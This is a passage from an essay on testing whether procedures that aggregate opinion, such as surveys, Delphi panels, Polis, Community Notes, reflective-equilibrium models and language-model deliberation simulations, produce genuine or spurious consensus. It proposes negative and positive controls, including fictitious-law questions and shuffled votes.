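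The method can give false positives, though its users do not always allow for them. *Social Values and Determinants of Cultural Fit in Quebec* argues that because the analysis is descriptive, researchers can apply it to a group many times without risking positive findings by chance. But if a researcher tries 30 ways of dividing her participants and highlights the groupings with the highest ratios, some of those ratios will be high by luck. To measure this effect, she could repeatedly shuffle each person's answers across the questions, rerun all 30 divisions after each shuffle, and record the highest ratio.

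### Questions about things that do not exist

Survey researchers can use a question about a law that does not exist as a negative control, because nobody can have a considered view on it. *Vanity Fair* (2019), a University of Cincinnati news item about the political scientist George Bishop, describes his best-known survey, in which he asked whether the government should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975. Bishop had invented the act, but a third of respondents gave a firm opinion on it. He called these answers "pseudo-opinions" and attributed them to social pressure.

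A later survey asked about repealing the "1995 Social Security Reform Act", which was also fictitious. Faunalytics' *The Illusion Of Public Opinion* reports that 22–25% of respondents offered an opinion. The lower figure is not evidence that people have become more candid, because the two surveys differed in the name of the act as well as the date.

Between two thirds and three quarters of respondents passed this test by not offering an opinion. Whether the survey as a whole passes depends on how the researcher reports the results. Suppose that of 1,000 people, 200 want to repeal the invented act, 133 want to keep it and 667 don't know. If she leaves out those who don't know, she will report that 60% favour repeal.

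The share of people who give an opinion on an invented law can also serve as a baseline for a real but obscure one. Suppose 33% of people give an opinion on the invented law and 40% give one on the real law. Let p be the share with genuine opinions on the real law, and assume that everyone else answers as readily as people did about the invented one. Then p + 0.33(1 − p) = 0.40, so p is about 10%, and about three quarters of the opinions on the real law would be pseudo-opinions.

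These answers need not be random, though. A person asked whether to repeal an imaginary "Social Security Reform Act" may say no because she guesses that repeal would hurt pensioners, and she cares about them. Her answer then reflects a real value. If many people reason this way, a procedure that finds agreement on protecting pensions has found a value they share, though it would still be wrong to report a shared view of the act. A researcher can check how much the wording contributes by asking half the sample whether to repeal the act and the other half whether to keep it. If most people in each half say yes, the wording of the question produced the majority.

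Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, used a similar question to look for people who were not answering honestly. It asked participants in an opt-in online survey, which people sign themselves up for, whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. The true share of Americans with such a licence rounds to 0%, but 12% of participants under 30 said yes, as did 24% of those who described themselves as Hispanic, compared with 2% of non-Hispanics.

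These people probably did not misunderstand the question. Pew Research Center explains that many opt-in surveys reward participation, which attracts people who rush through as many as they can without answering honestly. These respondents disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic, possibly because researchers want more people from those groups and are less likely to reject anyone who claims to belong to them. In a 2023 comparison with known figures, the average error for these groups was nearly twice that for the whole population.

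Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls from Bogus Respondents* (2020) compared six online sources with more than 60,000 interviews in total. In the widely used opt-in sources, Pew found that 4% to 7% of respondents were bogus, and that they tended to choose positive answers instead of answering at random. Random answers pull a result towards an even split, so they usually hide agreement. Positive answers would do more harm to a study of values because they create agreement that doesn't exist. If a quarter of a group says yes to everything and the rest are split evenly on a proposal, about 62% of the group will appear to support it.

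Removing bogus respondents can also introduce error. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) tested three ways of screening them out. One of these, matching respondents against voter records, increased the survey's error because it removed valid respondents along with bogus ones. A positive control, which applies the screen to respondents known to be genuine, would reveal this problem.

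A single impossible question catches everyone who always says yes, but only half of those who click at random and none of those who always say no. With five such questions, only one random clicker in 32 would pass all five. To catch people who always say no, the researcher needs a question to which every honest person would say yes.

### False feedback in expert panels

Asking people about a made-up law tests what they say when they have no opinion. Researchers have also lied to people about what a group thinks, to see whether they would give up their own opinions to match it.

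Most of this work concerns the Delphi technique, which the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, developed in the 1950s to collect expert judgments about the future. *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* (OBrien, 1978) describes the usual steps. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously. The organisers send them the median answer and the interquartile range (the middle half of the answers). The experts then reconsider, and those whose answers were atypical have to justify them. The organisers repeat this until opinions stop converging.

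Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reported that a wide spread of opinion in the first round usually narrowed with each further round. The experts may have learned from one another, they may have deferred to the average, or the dissenters may have left. OBrien cites one Delphi study that lost about 80% of its panel, and two in which only about 30% of people returned their questionnaires. If people with unusual views get tired of justifying them and drop out, the spread will shrink without anyone changing their mind.

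The usual definition of consensus can also hide disagreement. Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer, in a chapter of Linstone and Turoff's *The Delphi Method* (1975), give the example of an interquartile range no wider than two points on a ten-point scale. Suppose that 16 of 20 experts rate a goal 9 and the other four rate it 1. The interquartile range is zero, so the panel appears to agree perfectly, although a fifth of its members think the goal is almost worthless. Scheibe and colleagues would rather stop the survey rounds when the distribution of answers is stable, since a stable split between two camps is a result worth reporting.

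In their own experiment, a class of transportation planners weighed nine goals for a proposed road, such as safety and protecting the environment, on a scale from 1 to 9. After the first round, the organisers gave the class a true summary of the answers for eight of the goals. For the ninth, keeping construction and operating costs down, they altered the distribution so that the average looked much lower than it was. They chose this goal because the class already seemed to agree on it.

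In the second round, some participants moved towards the false average. The organisers then showed them the real results of that round, and in the third round most of the shift disappeared. Scheibe and colleagues suggest that participants felt free to return to their original view because the group appeared to be returning to it too. They also report a small shift that lasted to the end, and attribute it to the false feedback.

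The eight goals with honest feedback are a check on that last claim. Between the first round and the fourth, the average for costs changed by 0.28 points, while the averages for the other eight goals changed by 0 to 0.90 points, half of them by more than 0.25. The lasting shift is therefore no larger than the ordinary drift between rounds. The temporary shift in round two is better evidence that the feedback had an effect, though the experiment was small, with one altered goal in one class.

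OBrien cites three experiments in which researchers gave panels fictitious first-round results. In all three, the average opinion moved toward those results. OBrien concludes that the technique can guide opinion as well as collect it.

In *Investigating expert bias toward statistical group feedback in the Delphi Technique* (Tolon, 2005), participants with a background in mathematics estimated the areas of irregular shapes, a task with correct answers, and received deceptive figures presented as the group's response. Most of them moved towards those figures, and further rounds strengthened the effect. Their confidence in their answers mostly rose too. The road planners had recovered once they saw the real results, so repetition may be what makes agreement produced by false feedback last. A panel that repeatedly receives a distorted version of its own answers could become more united and more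 confident while becoming less accurate.

Because the shapes had known areas, Tolon could tell that the movement was a mistake. The road planners' movement is harder to judge. A planner who learns that her colleagues care little about costs might reasonably suspect that she has overlooked something and revise her answer, even though the evidence is false. The experiment shows that the final average depends partly on the feedback, so the organisers can't treat it as a combination of independent judgments. To find out whether the planners had really changed their minds, the organisers would have had to reveal the trick and ask again.

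Other results in the same book suggest that some of the movement is deference. In the road study, the participants who ended up closest to the most common answer were less satisfied with the results and reported learning less from the feedback. Scheibe and colleagues worry that people may conform in their written answers but keep their original views. Mulgrave and Ducanis gave a Delphi questionnaire to 98 graduate students, most of them schoolteachers, who had also taken a test of dogmatism. They expected dogmatic students to change their answers less often than others, but the dogmatic students changed them more. They explain that dogmatic people look for an authority, and that the group's median was the only one available.

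Researchers have also tested whether expertise matters in an expert panel by putting non-experts through the same procedure. This resembles a negative-control exposure because the replacements lack the expertise being tested. OBrien recounts that an earlier study asked 58 senior scientists and science administrators how technology would affect American values. Welty put the same questions to 192 engineering students and later to 43 sociology students, and found no significant differences. Bedford compared 26 experts on communications and related fields with 25 housewives and found remarkably few differences in their forecasts about communications in the home.

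These results don't show that the panels' answers were wrong. Engineering students may know as much about American values as senior scientists do, and Welty concluded that expertise may be irrelevant to questions of value. Real differences between small groups can also fail to reach statistical significance. But an organisation that presents such a result as expert consensus implies that expertise shaped it, and there was no evidence in these studies that it did. Expertise did matter in Nutt's study of health planning, where experts produced considerably better plans than consumers did.

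### Control runs for newer tools

Online tools now combine the views of far more people than a Delphi panel could. Polis, Community Notes and the Habermas Machine define agreement in different ways, so the same control input should affect them differently.

In Polis, participants write short statements about an issue and vote to agree, disagree or pass on one another's statements. The software places people who vote alike near each other on a map, sorts them into opinion groups and highlights statements that are popular in all the groups. The results imply both that people divide into these groups and that the groups agree on the highlighted statements, and each claim needs its own control.

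Clustering methods like those Polis uses will split almost any crowd into groups. If opinions follow a bell curve, with most people in the middle and no camps, cutting the curve in half still gives two groups whose averages are 1.6 standard deviations apart, which looks like a substantial divide. To check for real camps, a tester could shuffle the votes on each statement among the participants. This keeps each statement's popularity but breaks any link between a person's votes on different statements. If the shuffled votes produce groups that are just as distinct, the original groups are not evidence of a divided public.

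Shuffled votes, like resampled choices, preserve any preference that everyone shares, so they can't be used to test agreement between camps. A tester can use coin flips instead. If 20 people in two fixed groups of ten vote at random on 50 statements, the chance that at least seven people in both groups agree with a given statement is about 3%, so on average one or two of the 50 will appear to have support from both groups. With 100 people in each group, the chance that at least 70% of both groups agree with even one statement is negligible. Polis forms its groups from the same votes, which would change the exact numbers, but a small conversation still needs a stricter standard than a large one.

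Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, lets users attach corrections or context to posts. Other users rate the notes, and a note becomes visible to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The core of the system is a formula that predicts each rating:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

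The last term accounts for ratings that follow people's usual sides. Suppose the overall average is 0.5, on a scale where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful, and raters have viewpoints of +1 or −1. If everyone on one side rates a note 1 and everyone on the other rates it 0, a note viewpoint of 0.5 explains all the ratings, which leaves the note's helpfulness at zero. If 90% of both sides like the note, its viewpoint is zero and its helpfulness is 0.4. When the two sides oppose each other, the method should therefore abstain by design and keep the note hidden.

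Random ratings are a better test of this system, because a note with few ratings can score well by luck. If five people rate each of 1,000 notes by flipping a coin, about 31 notes will get five favourable ratings. The algorithm reduces this risk by pulling the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero, and running it on coin-flip ratings would show how many still score well. Planted agreement is a more serious problem. If both sides believe the same rumour, a note that repeats it can earn high ratings from everyone, and the formula cannot distinguish it from a good note.

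The Habermas Machine always returns a winning statement, so it cannot abstain. Comparing it with human mediators is not a negative control, because a mediator also works from the group's real opinions.

Swapping statements between groups would be more informative. Suppose 20 groups discuss whether to lower the voting age, and the machine writes a statement for each. The tester shows every group its own statement and one written for another group, without saying which is which. If people endorse the other group's statement just as strongly, the machine has probably written something nearly anyone would accept, rather than something particular to the group. The tester should also include groups whose members reject every compromise in advance, and check whether endorsement falls.

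A version of Bishop's question can test summaries written by language models. A city could give a model 500 comments about its parks, none of which mentions lighting, and ask what residents agree on about floodlights. The correct answer is that the comments don't address floodlights. If the model answers that residents want lighting that balances safety and wildlife, it has attributed a pseudo-opinion to 500 people. As a positive control, the city could add 400 comments in favor of brighter lights and check that the model now reports that view.

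## Tests on reflection and extrapolation

Voting rules, surveys and summaries work with the opinions people have now. Testing an extrapolation also requires knowing how further thought can affect an opinion. Philosophers often describe careful moral thinking as a search for reflective equilibrium. A person starts with judgments about particular cases and looks for principles that explain them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises one or the other, and she stops when her principles and judgments agree.

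Nelson Goodman proposed the method of reflective equilibrium in the 1950s as a way to justify rules of logic and prediction. John Rawls later gave it that name and applied it to ethics. Goodman admitted that the method looks circular, because rules and particular inferences are used to support each other. He thought the circle was harmless and that the agreement between them was "the only justification needed for either".

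On one account, the most anyone can ask of a view is that it survives reflection. One way to test this account is to find a view we know is wrong and see whether reflection removes it.

### A fallacy that survives reflection

Stich and Nisbett (1980), in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning*, chose the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a number becomes more likely to come up the longer it has failed to. Their argument runs as follows:

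1. According to Goodman, a rule of inference is justified if it fits the inferences that people make and accept on reflection.
2. Many gamblers make inferences that follow the gambler's fallacy.
3. These gamblers would also accept the fallacy as a general rule if someone stated it to them.
4. The rule therefore fits their practice, and Goodman's account makes it justified for them.
5. The rule is plainly invalid, since earlier throws of fair dice have no effect on later ones.
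6. Goodman's account of justification is therefore wrong.

The third premise is the least secure. Stich and Nisbett acknowledge that they have less evidence that people endorse such rules than that people follow them. Their best example is Henry Coppée, a philosophy professor whose 1874 logic textbook taught that a face of a die that has not come up in many throws becomes almost certain to come up. In *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, Stich (1988) argues that the number of such people doesn't matter, because if Goodman is explaining what "justified" means, one possible person who keeps the fallacy after reflection is enough to refute him. This is a good reply to a definition, but someone who plans to use reflection as a procedure still needs to know how often it fails.

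Another of their examples comes close to being a negative control. They describe experiments in which people judged a medical treatment from figures like these:

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 581 | 83 |
| Untreated | 287 | 41 |

In both groups, 87.5% of patients recovered, so the figures give no reason to think that the treatment works, but many people concluded that it did. Some pointed to the 581 treated patients who recovered, and others added that far fewer treated patients did not. They were also willing to accept the general rule behind this reasoning, so their practice was consistent with their rule.

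A defender of Goodman could say that these people haven't reflected enough. Stich and Nisbett agree that a gambler will often give up the fallacy if someone asks how past throws could influence future ones. But they also argued to a few people who had rejected the fallacy that a fair coin must produce about as many heads as tails in the long run, so extra tails have to follow a run of heads. Some began to doubt their correct view, and the researchers stopped there for moral reasons. The result of reflection may therefore depend on which argument a person hears, and a procedure that extrapolates her views has to choose the arguments.

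Stich and Nisbett considered relying on the reflective equilibrium of experts, which would exclude the gambler. They rejected this as a definition because someone who disagrees with the experts may be foolish but is not contradicting herself. They concluded that calling a rule justified means saying that it fits the reflective practice of whichever people the speaker considers appropriate. Statisticians are an obvious choice for questions about dice, but the choice is much less obvious for questions about values.

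### Starting from absurd convictions

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath made a related objection about ethics in 2010. They considered a thinker with absurd initial convictions, such as a man who is certain that he ought to kill a stranger now and then. He looks for principles that fit this conviction, drops a few milder judgments that conflict with it, and reaches equilibrium. His views are now coherent, but he has no better reason to kill anyone than he had before. Kelly and McGrath concluded that reflective equilibrium is too weak to justify a view by itself. They would begin with judgments that the person is already justified in holding, so part of the justification has to come from something other than reflection.

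The usual defence is to require wide reflective equilibrium, in which a person's moral views must also fit her background theories, such as her beliefs about psychology, society and how people come to know things. The man would have to explain why nearly everyone else rejects his conviction, and whether an illness or a bad upbringing might have caused it. This gives him many more chances to notice that something is wrong, but doesn't guarantee that he will, because his background theories could be just as strange as his morals.

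Wide equilibrium is also harder to test. Stich calls it a "dubious virtue" of the wide version that clear counterexamples are hard to produce, because it is hard to show that anyone has reached a wide equilibrium. If a gambler still commits the gambler's fallacy after a week of discussion, a defender can always say that he needed more time.

### Reflection by computer

A computer model avoids this problem because a researcher can check whether it has reached equilibrium. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, built one in which an imaginary thinker accepts or rejects sentences from a fixed list. She has a set of commitments, which are the sentences she accepts, and a theory, which is a set of principles from the same list. The list comes with valid arguments that link some sentences to others. Her position gets three scores:

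- **Account** measures how closely her commitments match what her theory implies.
- **Systematicity** is higher when the theory has few principles and many implications.
- **Faithfulness** measures how much she has kept of her initial commitments.

The total is a weighted sum,

Z = α(A) × account + α(S) × systematicity + α(F) × faithfulness

where the three weights add up to 1. The thinker first picks the theory that gives the highest total with her present commitments, then picks the commitments that give the highest total with that theory, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. She is in full equilibrium if no other position has a higher total and her theory implies exactly what she is committed to.

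*Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel 2023) illustrates the model with trolley problems. Suppose Greta starts with three convictions: (1) a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages from rioters; (2) a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five; and (3) a bystander must not push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. The principle "You must let five die if saving them requires killing one" fits the first and third convictions but contradicts the second. In the model, with weights of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, Greta adopts the principle and decides that diverting the trolley is wrong.

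The choice of weights can change whether Greta revises her convictions. In an example with invented scores, her revised position gets 1 for account, 0.6 for systematicity and 0.7 for faithfulness, while keeping all three convictions alongside the principle gets 0.7, 0.6 and 1. Under Freivogel's weights the totals are 0.83 and 0.70, so she revises. With the same values and arguments but weights of 0.40, 0.10 and 0.50, the totals would be 0.81 and 0.84, and she would keep her conviction about the trolley.

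Beisbart and colleagues prove that the process always stops, because there are finitely many positions and the total never falls. It therefore can't abstain by running forever, but it can abstain by stopping at a position that is not a full equilibrium. In 500 runs from random starting points, 95% ended at a position with the highest possible total, and about three quarters of those were full equilibria.

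### Agreement from random convictions

Freivogel used the model to test whether reflection brings people's views closer together. He generated 13,000 random sets of arguments about seven unnamed sentences, and gave each set to two simulated thinkers with random initial commitments. This is very close to a negative control, although he does not present it as one. The commitments have no content and no real person holds them, so the two thinkers share no values for reflection to uncover.

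Of the 26,000 thinkers, 13,621 (52%) reached at least one full equilibrium, and 77% of those could reach only one. The others could reach more than one from the same start, because the model sometimes selected at random between equally good revisions. Both thinkers had exactly one possible equilibrium in 2,444 pairs, and it was the same one in 648 of those pairs (27%).

Freivogel considers it respectable that 27% of pairs of thinkers with random convictions ended in the same place, but a tester can use that figure as a baseline. If a researcher ran the model on real people's convictions and got the same result, this would be no evidence that those people had shared underlying values. The baseline is only approximate, since Freivogel spread the differences between paired thinkers evenly, so some pairs started out quite similar.

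He also measured weaker kinds of agreement, including compatibility. Two positions are compatible if a person could accept both without contradiction. Before reflection, 7% of pairs were compatible, and afterwards 31% were. Part of this increase has little to do with agreement, because a thinker who contradicts herself is incompatible with everyone, and many of the random thinkers contradicted themselves at first. Resolving those contradictions would make more pairs compatible even if nobody had moved closer to anyone else.

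A second measure, similarity, is the fraction of sentences that two thinkers treat alike. Its average rose from 0.46 to 0.57 after reflection. But two people who accepted or rejected each sentence by coin flip would average 0.50, so reflection left the thinkers only slightly more alike than chance.

Freivogel suspects that systematicity causes the agreement, because few theories are both short and far-reaching, and different thinkers will tend to find the same ones. He reran the simulations with other weights:

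| Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Same single equilibrium | Compatible before | Compatible after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 15% | 13% | 23% |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 24% | 13% | 30% |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 31% | 5% | 31% |
| 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 27% | 7% | 31% |
| 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 34% | 18% | 57% |

The table only partly supports his explanation. In the last three rows, where faithfulness has the same weight, final compatibility did not change when systematicity rose from 0.20 to 0.35, but nearly doubled when it rose to 0.55. Faithfulness seems to matter too, since thinkers who hold on to their initial convictions agree less often. The researcher sets the weights, so she partly decides how much agreement the model produces.

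Simplicity may be a good guide to the truth, so thinkers who converge on a simple theory may have learned something. That view is respectable in science but more doubtful in ethics, where people might care about several things that no short theory covers. A procedure that strongly favors short theories would then make its users' values look more unified than they are.

In further simulations, Freivogel took 30 sets of arguments and, for each, started a thinker from every one of the 2,186 possible sets of commitments. Typically, about 870 of these thinkers reached full equilibrium, and they ended in only 22 different positions. Reflection therefore eliminates most positions, but for every sentence in all 30 cases, at least one equilibrium included it and at least one included its negation. A thinker with a suitable starting point could therefore come to accept any sentence, much as Kelly and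 McGrath feared. Freivogel doesn't think this is a serious problem, because real people who discovered such a disagreement would take it as a reason to think again, which the simulated thinkers cannot do.

Crude procedures can serve as another comparison. Freivogel's poster *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?* compares the model with two. One finds the shortest set of principles that implies the initial commitments and adopts whatever follows from it. The other keeps the initial commitments if they are consistent and otherwise drops one at random. Over 11,250 set-ups, the model did better than both at moving away from poor starting points, but only with certain weights, mostly those that favoured account and systematicity. Freivogel used the crude procedures to test whether reflection is too conservative, but they would be just as useful for testing agreement. If dropping random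 commitments also made many more pairs compatible, the increase from 7% to 31% would mostly reflect the removal of contradictions.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter's *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (2023) gives less reason to expect agreement. In its model, thinkers meet cases one at a time, as philosophers do when someone invents a new thought experiment. When an intuition conflicts with a principle, a thinker can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the principle or become more tolerant of exceptions. Every thinker is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but communities rarely settled on a small number of equilibria. Thinkers could diverge even when they shared intuitions, began with the same principles and revised them in the same way.

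The two models are compatible, because Freivogel measured whether agreement increased, while Baumgaertner and Lassiter asked whether a whole community ended up in nearly the same place. Baumgaertner and Lassiter infer that when real communities do agree, it is probably in large part because their members influenced one another. If private reflection rarely leads to a shared answer, most of the convergence in the output of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) might come from the conversations it simulates, so a tester would want to see how much convergence remains without them.

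### Defending an answer one never gave

Researchers can ask a person to explain her view and see whether she stands by it, instead of modelling her reflection. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tested something similar in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). Participants marked how far they agreed with a series of moral statements on a paper form. The researchers then used a magic trick to reverse the meaning of two statements without changing the participants' marks. A person who had agreed that an action was wrong now appeared to have agreed that it was acceptable. They then asked participants to read the statements aloud and explain their answers.

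Psychologists call the failure to notice such a switch "choice blindness". In this experiment, 69% of participants missed at least one of the two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

The reversed statements are a negative control for the idea that a person's considered view is whatever she endorses when asked to reflect. The answer on the form was not hers, so a sound test should not find that she endorses it. If she argues well for it, that is therefore weak evidence that she held the view before. Some participants may instead have noticed the change and felt too awkward to say so, and others may have had no firm opinion to reverse. Either would still be a problem for a procedure that takes people's explanations at face value.

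Language models show a similar pattern. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), Jang, Min and colleagues gave simulated citizens an argument against their current position on nuclear power and varied only its supposed source. When the label attributed the argument to the agent's own previous turn, 81% to 93% of agents changed sides, depending on the model. Labels naming an expert or another participant had much less effect. A system that simulates someone's reflection by feeding a model its own earlier output could therefore lock in an early mistake.

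### Inferring values from choices

Before an AI can extrapolate a person's values, it has to infer them, usually from the person's choices. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always chooses doctors who take time to explain the options, and who all happen to be family doctors. An assistant could conclude either that she wants good explanations or that she wants family doctors, because her past choices fit both.

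The benchmark creates many coincidences of this kind. Each test starts with examples of an imaginary user choosing between two AI agents. The agent she chooses always has the same moral value, such as avoiding harm, and the same surface feature, such as formal language. The other agent always has a rival value, such as justice, and informal language. The model then predicts her choice between an informal agent that avoids harm and a formal one that promotes justice. The score is the share of predictions that follow the value.

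Nine models averaged 0.30 across more than 100,000 predictions, and every model scored below the 0.50 expected from guessing. Providing 40 examples instead of five made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the score fell to 0.25, apparently because the surface features kept appearing in their reasoning. Explicit instructions to follow the deeper value raised the score only to 0.33.

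The examples support both explanations equally well, so a fully cautious method would not choose between them. A score of 0 or 1 would require an assumption that the user's choices don't justify, as with Clara and her tea. Most people would prefer an assistant that assumes people care more about harm than about formal language, but that assumption is about people in general. The low scores show that the models were biased toward the opposite assumption.

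The results with the instruction to follow the value are more informative, because the instruction removes the ambiguity and the models still mostly followed the surface feature. They did well when the researchers told them which values were involved, so their difficulty seems to be identifying the value behind a series of choices. In one check on the material, people who knew the user's preferred value predicted her choice correctly 91% of the time. But Ashkinaze and colleagues report no human score for the full task, which requires inferring the value, so it is unclear how far below people the models were. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

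A tester could add two simple controls. In one, the user's choices in the examples would be random, and the model should decline to predict the next one. In the other, the value would stay constant while the surface features varied, so the two would no longer coincide and the model would have a fair chance to find the value.

### Simulated reflection

Some researchers have used language models to simulate how opinions change. They usually compare the results with deliberative polls, which, as *DeliberationBench* (2026) explains, are meant to reveal what a representative group would think if its members had time and resources to consider an issue. These polls are probably the nearest thing to extrapolation that anyone does with real people. Organisers survey the participants, give them balanced information and a chance to discuss it, and then survey them again.

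Jang and colleagues simulated such discussions with six language models. In each room, six agents with the profiles of Korean citizens discussed a policy question for three rounds. Between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides. On six of seven questions, rooms ended at nearly the same position whether they had started unanimous on one side, unanimous on the other or evenly divided.

The starting point hardly affected the results, most likely because the rooms drifted towards the model's own default. They ended on the side that most of the simulated citizens had favoured in an initial survey, and on five of the seven questions the real population's opinion lay outside the range of results. Restarting a procedure from different positions can show that an answer is stable, but it can't show whose views the answer reflects.

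The researchers also ran a control they call a sealed monologue, in which the agents went through the same three rounds but each saw only its own earlier contributions. In five of the six models, the rooms' final results were almost the same as before. In a second control, agents answered the survey again without speaking. About 16% of answers changed, and the rooms stayed close to an even split. Most of the movement therefore came from agents producing their own arguments, and a small part came from the other agents. In Shao's experiments with the card task, by contrast, separating the agents sharply reduced agreement in ordinary chat mode, so the effect of isolation has to be measured for each system.

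This was not visible in the transcripts. Independent language-model judges rated the discussions as respectful and increasingly responsive, and rated the monologues at least as highly as the discussions for justification, respect and concern for the common good. A city that read the transcripts would think people were persuading one another.

Jang and colleagues also simulated a real deliberative poll from 2017, in which South Koreans considered whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Among people who chose a side, support for finishing them was 57.0% initially, 59.3% after the panel studied the issue and 59.2% after a three-day session. The session is a useful natural control because net support barely changed during it. The simulated discussions changed support by up to 18 percentage points, and all six models ended with a majority against the reactors. The simulation was much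 thinner than the real session, which had experts and moderators, but that does little to explain why it produced a larger change.

Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, used a different control, in which they changed the reading material. They simulated 526 American voters who had taken part in a deliberative poll in 2019, and compared how real and simulated voters' opinions of the opposing party changed. Negative numbers mean less hostility on a scale from 0 to 10:

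| Who answered | After balanced policy briefings | After articles on pasta, gardening and chess |
|---|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 | not tested |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | −0.75 |

An article about pasta should not change anyone's opinion of the other party, but in both models it reduced hostility by 0.75 points, more than three times as much as a real deliberative poll did. Wali and Tayyab argue from this that political content makes GPT-5.1 more hostile, since the increase disappeared when they removed that content. But if irrelevant text can move the answers this much, they can't attribute all of Gemini's 1.36-point shift to the briefings. The identical shift in both models suggests that something in the set-up may be responsible, such as placing any long text before the question. Asking the questions twice with no text in between would help test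 this, but Wali and Tayyab acknowledge that they have no such baseline.

The real participants also had moderated discussions and met experts, while the simulated ones only read. This complicates the comparison between people and models, but it doesn't affect the comparison between policy and pasta.

### Coherence without better judgment

Other researchers try to improve a model's answers by making them fit together. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that closely resembles reflective equilibrium. After the model answers a set of questions, the procedure repeatedly picks one question and has the model answer it again in light of all its other answers. Such methods can make a model more accurate without outside information about which answers are correct.

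Qiu and colleagues show mathematically that the method's success depends on whether the model's initial assumptions are already a good approximation to whatever produces the correct answers. This condition plausibly holds for many factual questions, since most of what people write about geography, for example, is true. For values, Kelly and McGrath's objection applies again, because a model with bad initial assumptions could become more coherent without becoming wiser.

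De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tested whether practice in moral argument improves moral judgment. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to confirm that no action could satisfy both of the duties in conflict. A small language model wrote competing arguments about each dilemma and judged which were better, and training rewarded the winners. These are its results on separate tests, before and after:

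| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places, in ambiguous cases | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story, from both sides of a dispute | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Identifies the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Training made the model more consistent and more decisive but did not improve its judgment. In the second row, its verdict on the same quarrel favors whichever party is describing it. Someone who checked only whether its answers stayed the same when the order changed would have thought the training succeeded.

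The researchers also put four worked examples in the untrained model's prompt. Carefully chosen examples reduced the rate of changed verdicts to 2.1%. Arbitrary examples reduced it to 4.3%, still lower than training had achieved, but did not reduce the model's tendency to side with the storyteller. The arbitrary examples are a useful control because they show that a model can become much more consistent without learning anything relevant about morality.

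Nobody has run CEV itself. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* points out that doing so would require solving the whole problem of extrapolation, and the existing simulations cover a few rounds of discussion or a few pages of reading. Yudkowsky's rule for leaving questions open is therefore untested, and none of the simulated deliberations had such a rule. Jang and colleagues' agents had to choose one of two positions on each policy question, and every room produced a result.

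## Running a test and reading its result

Suppose a city wants to know whether residents value quiet, wildlife, sport, children's play or public events most in its parks. It receives 500 comments online. A language model reads them, writes a statement that puts one value first, and estimates what share of the commenters support it. If the estimate is at least 70%, the city announces that residents share this value. Otherwise the program returns "no shared priority found". The figures are invented.

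The city wants to know how often the program would announce a shared value when there isn't one. It can find out in six steps:

1. Name the bias that could create false agreement.
2. Build negative controls that are open to the same bias.
3. Build positive controls, in which most writers do agree.
4. Write down what counts as convergence and how much false convergence is acceptable.
5. Run the real comments and all the controls through the same program.
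6. Publish every result, including failed and abandoned runs.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) took similar steps to measure whether retraining had changed how language models behave. Several of his precautions are useful here.

### Building the controls

The city suspects that the model smooths over disagreement, which would push its estimates of support upwards. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem with real comments in *When Models Disagree*. They gave four language models 1,260 public comments on a US rule about what shops must stock if they accept food stamps. All four correctly identified whether a comment supported the rule 93–96% of the time, but they agreed much less about what the comments argued. The deepest of these disagreements disappeared when the researchers gave the models a fixed list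 of 17 categories, but the researchers conclude that the list had suppressed the disagreements without resolving them. The city's list of five values could similarly obscure the views of a resident who wants quiet on weekdays and festivals in summer.

To make a negative control, the city has a different language model rewrite each real comment so that it puts a randomly chosen value first. The length, tone and spelling mistakes stay the same. "My kids love the swings, so fix those before anything else" might become "My kids love the ducks, so protect those before anything else". Each value comes first in exactly 100 comments, so none has more than 20% support. Staff check a sample of the rewritten comments, and the city repeats the process until it has 200 different control sets.

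Running ten sets 20 times each would also make 200 runs, but they would be much weaker evidence, because one badly written set could cause 20 failures. Kaplan had a similar problem with questions he asked in six different wordings, so he counted all the wordings of a question as one piece of evidence.

A control can also test one particular explanation. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* reports that language models' summaries represented unusual opinions less well than other opinions, by an average of 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two groups differed in size, which might have caused the gap. The researchers therefore randomly sorted opinions into groups of the same sizes as the original ones, and the gap shrank to between 0.001 and 0.002. This rules out group size as the explanation but doesn't test any others.

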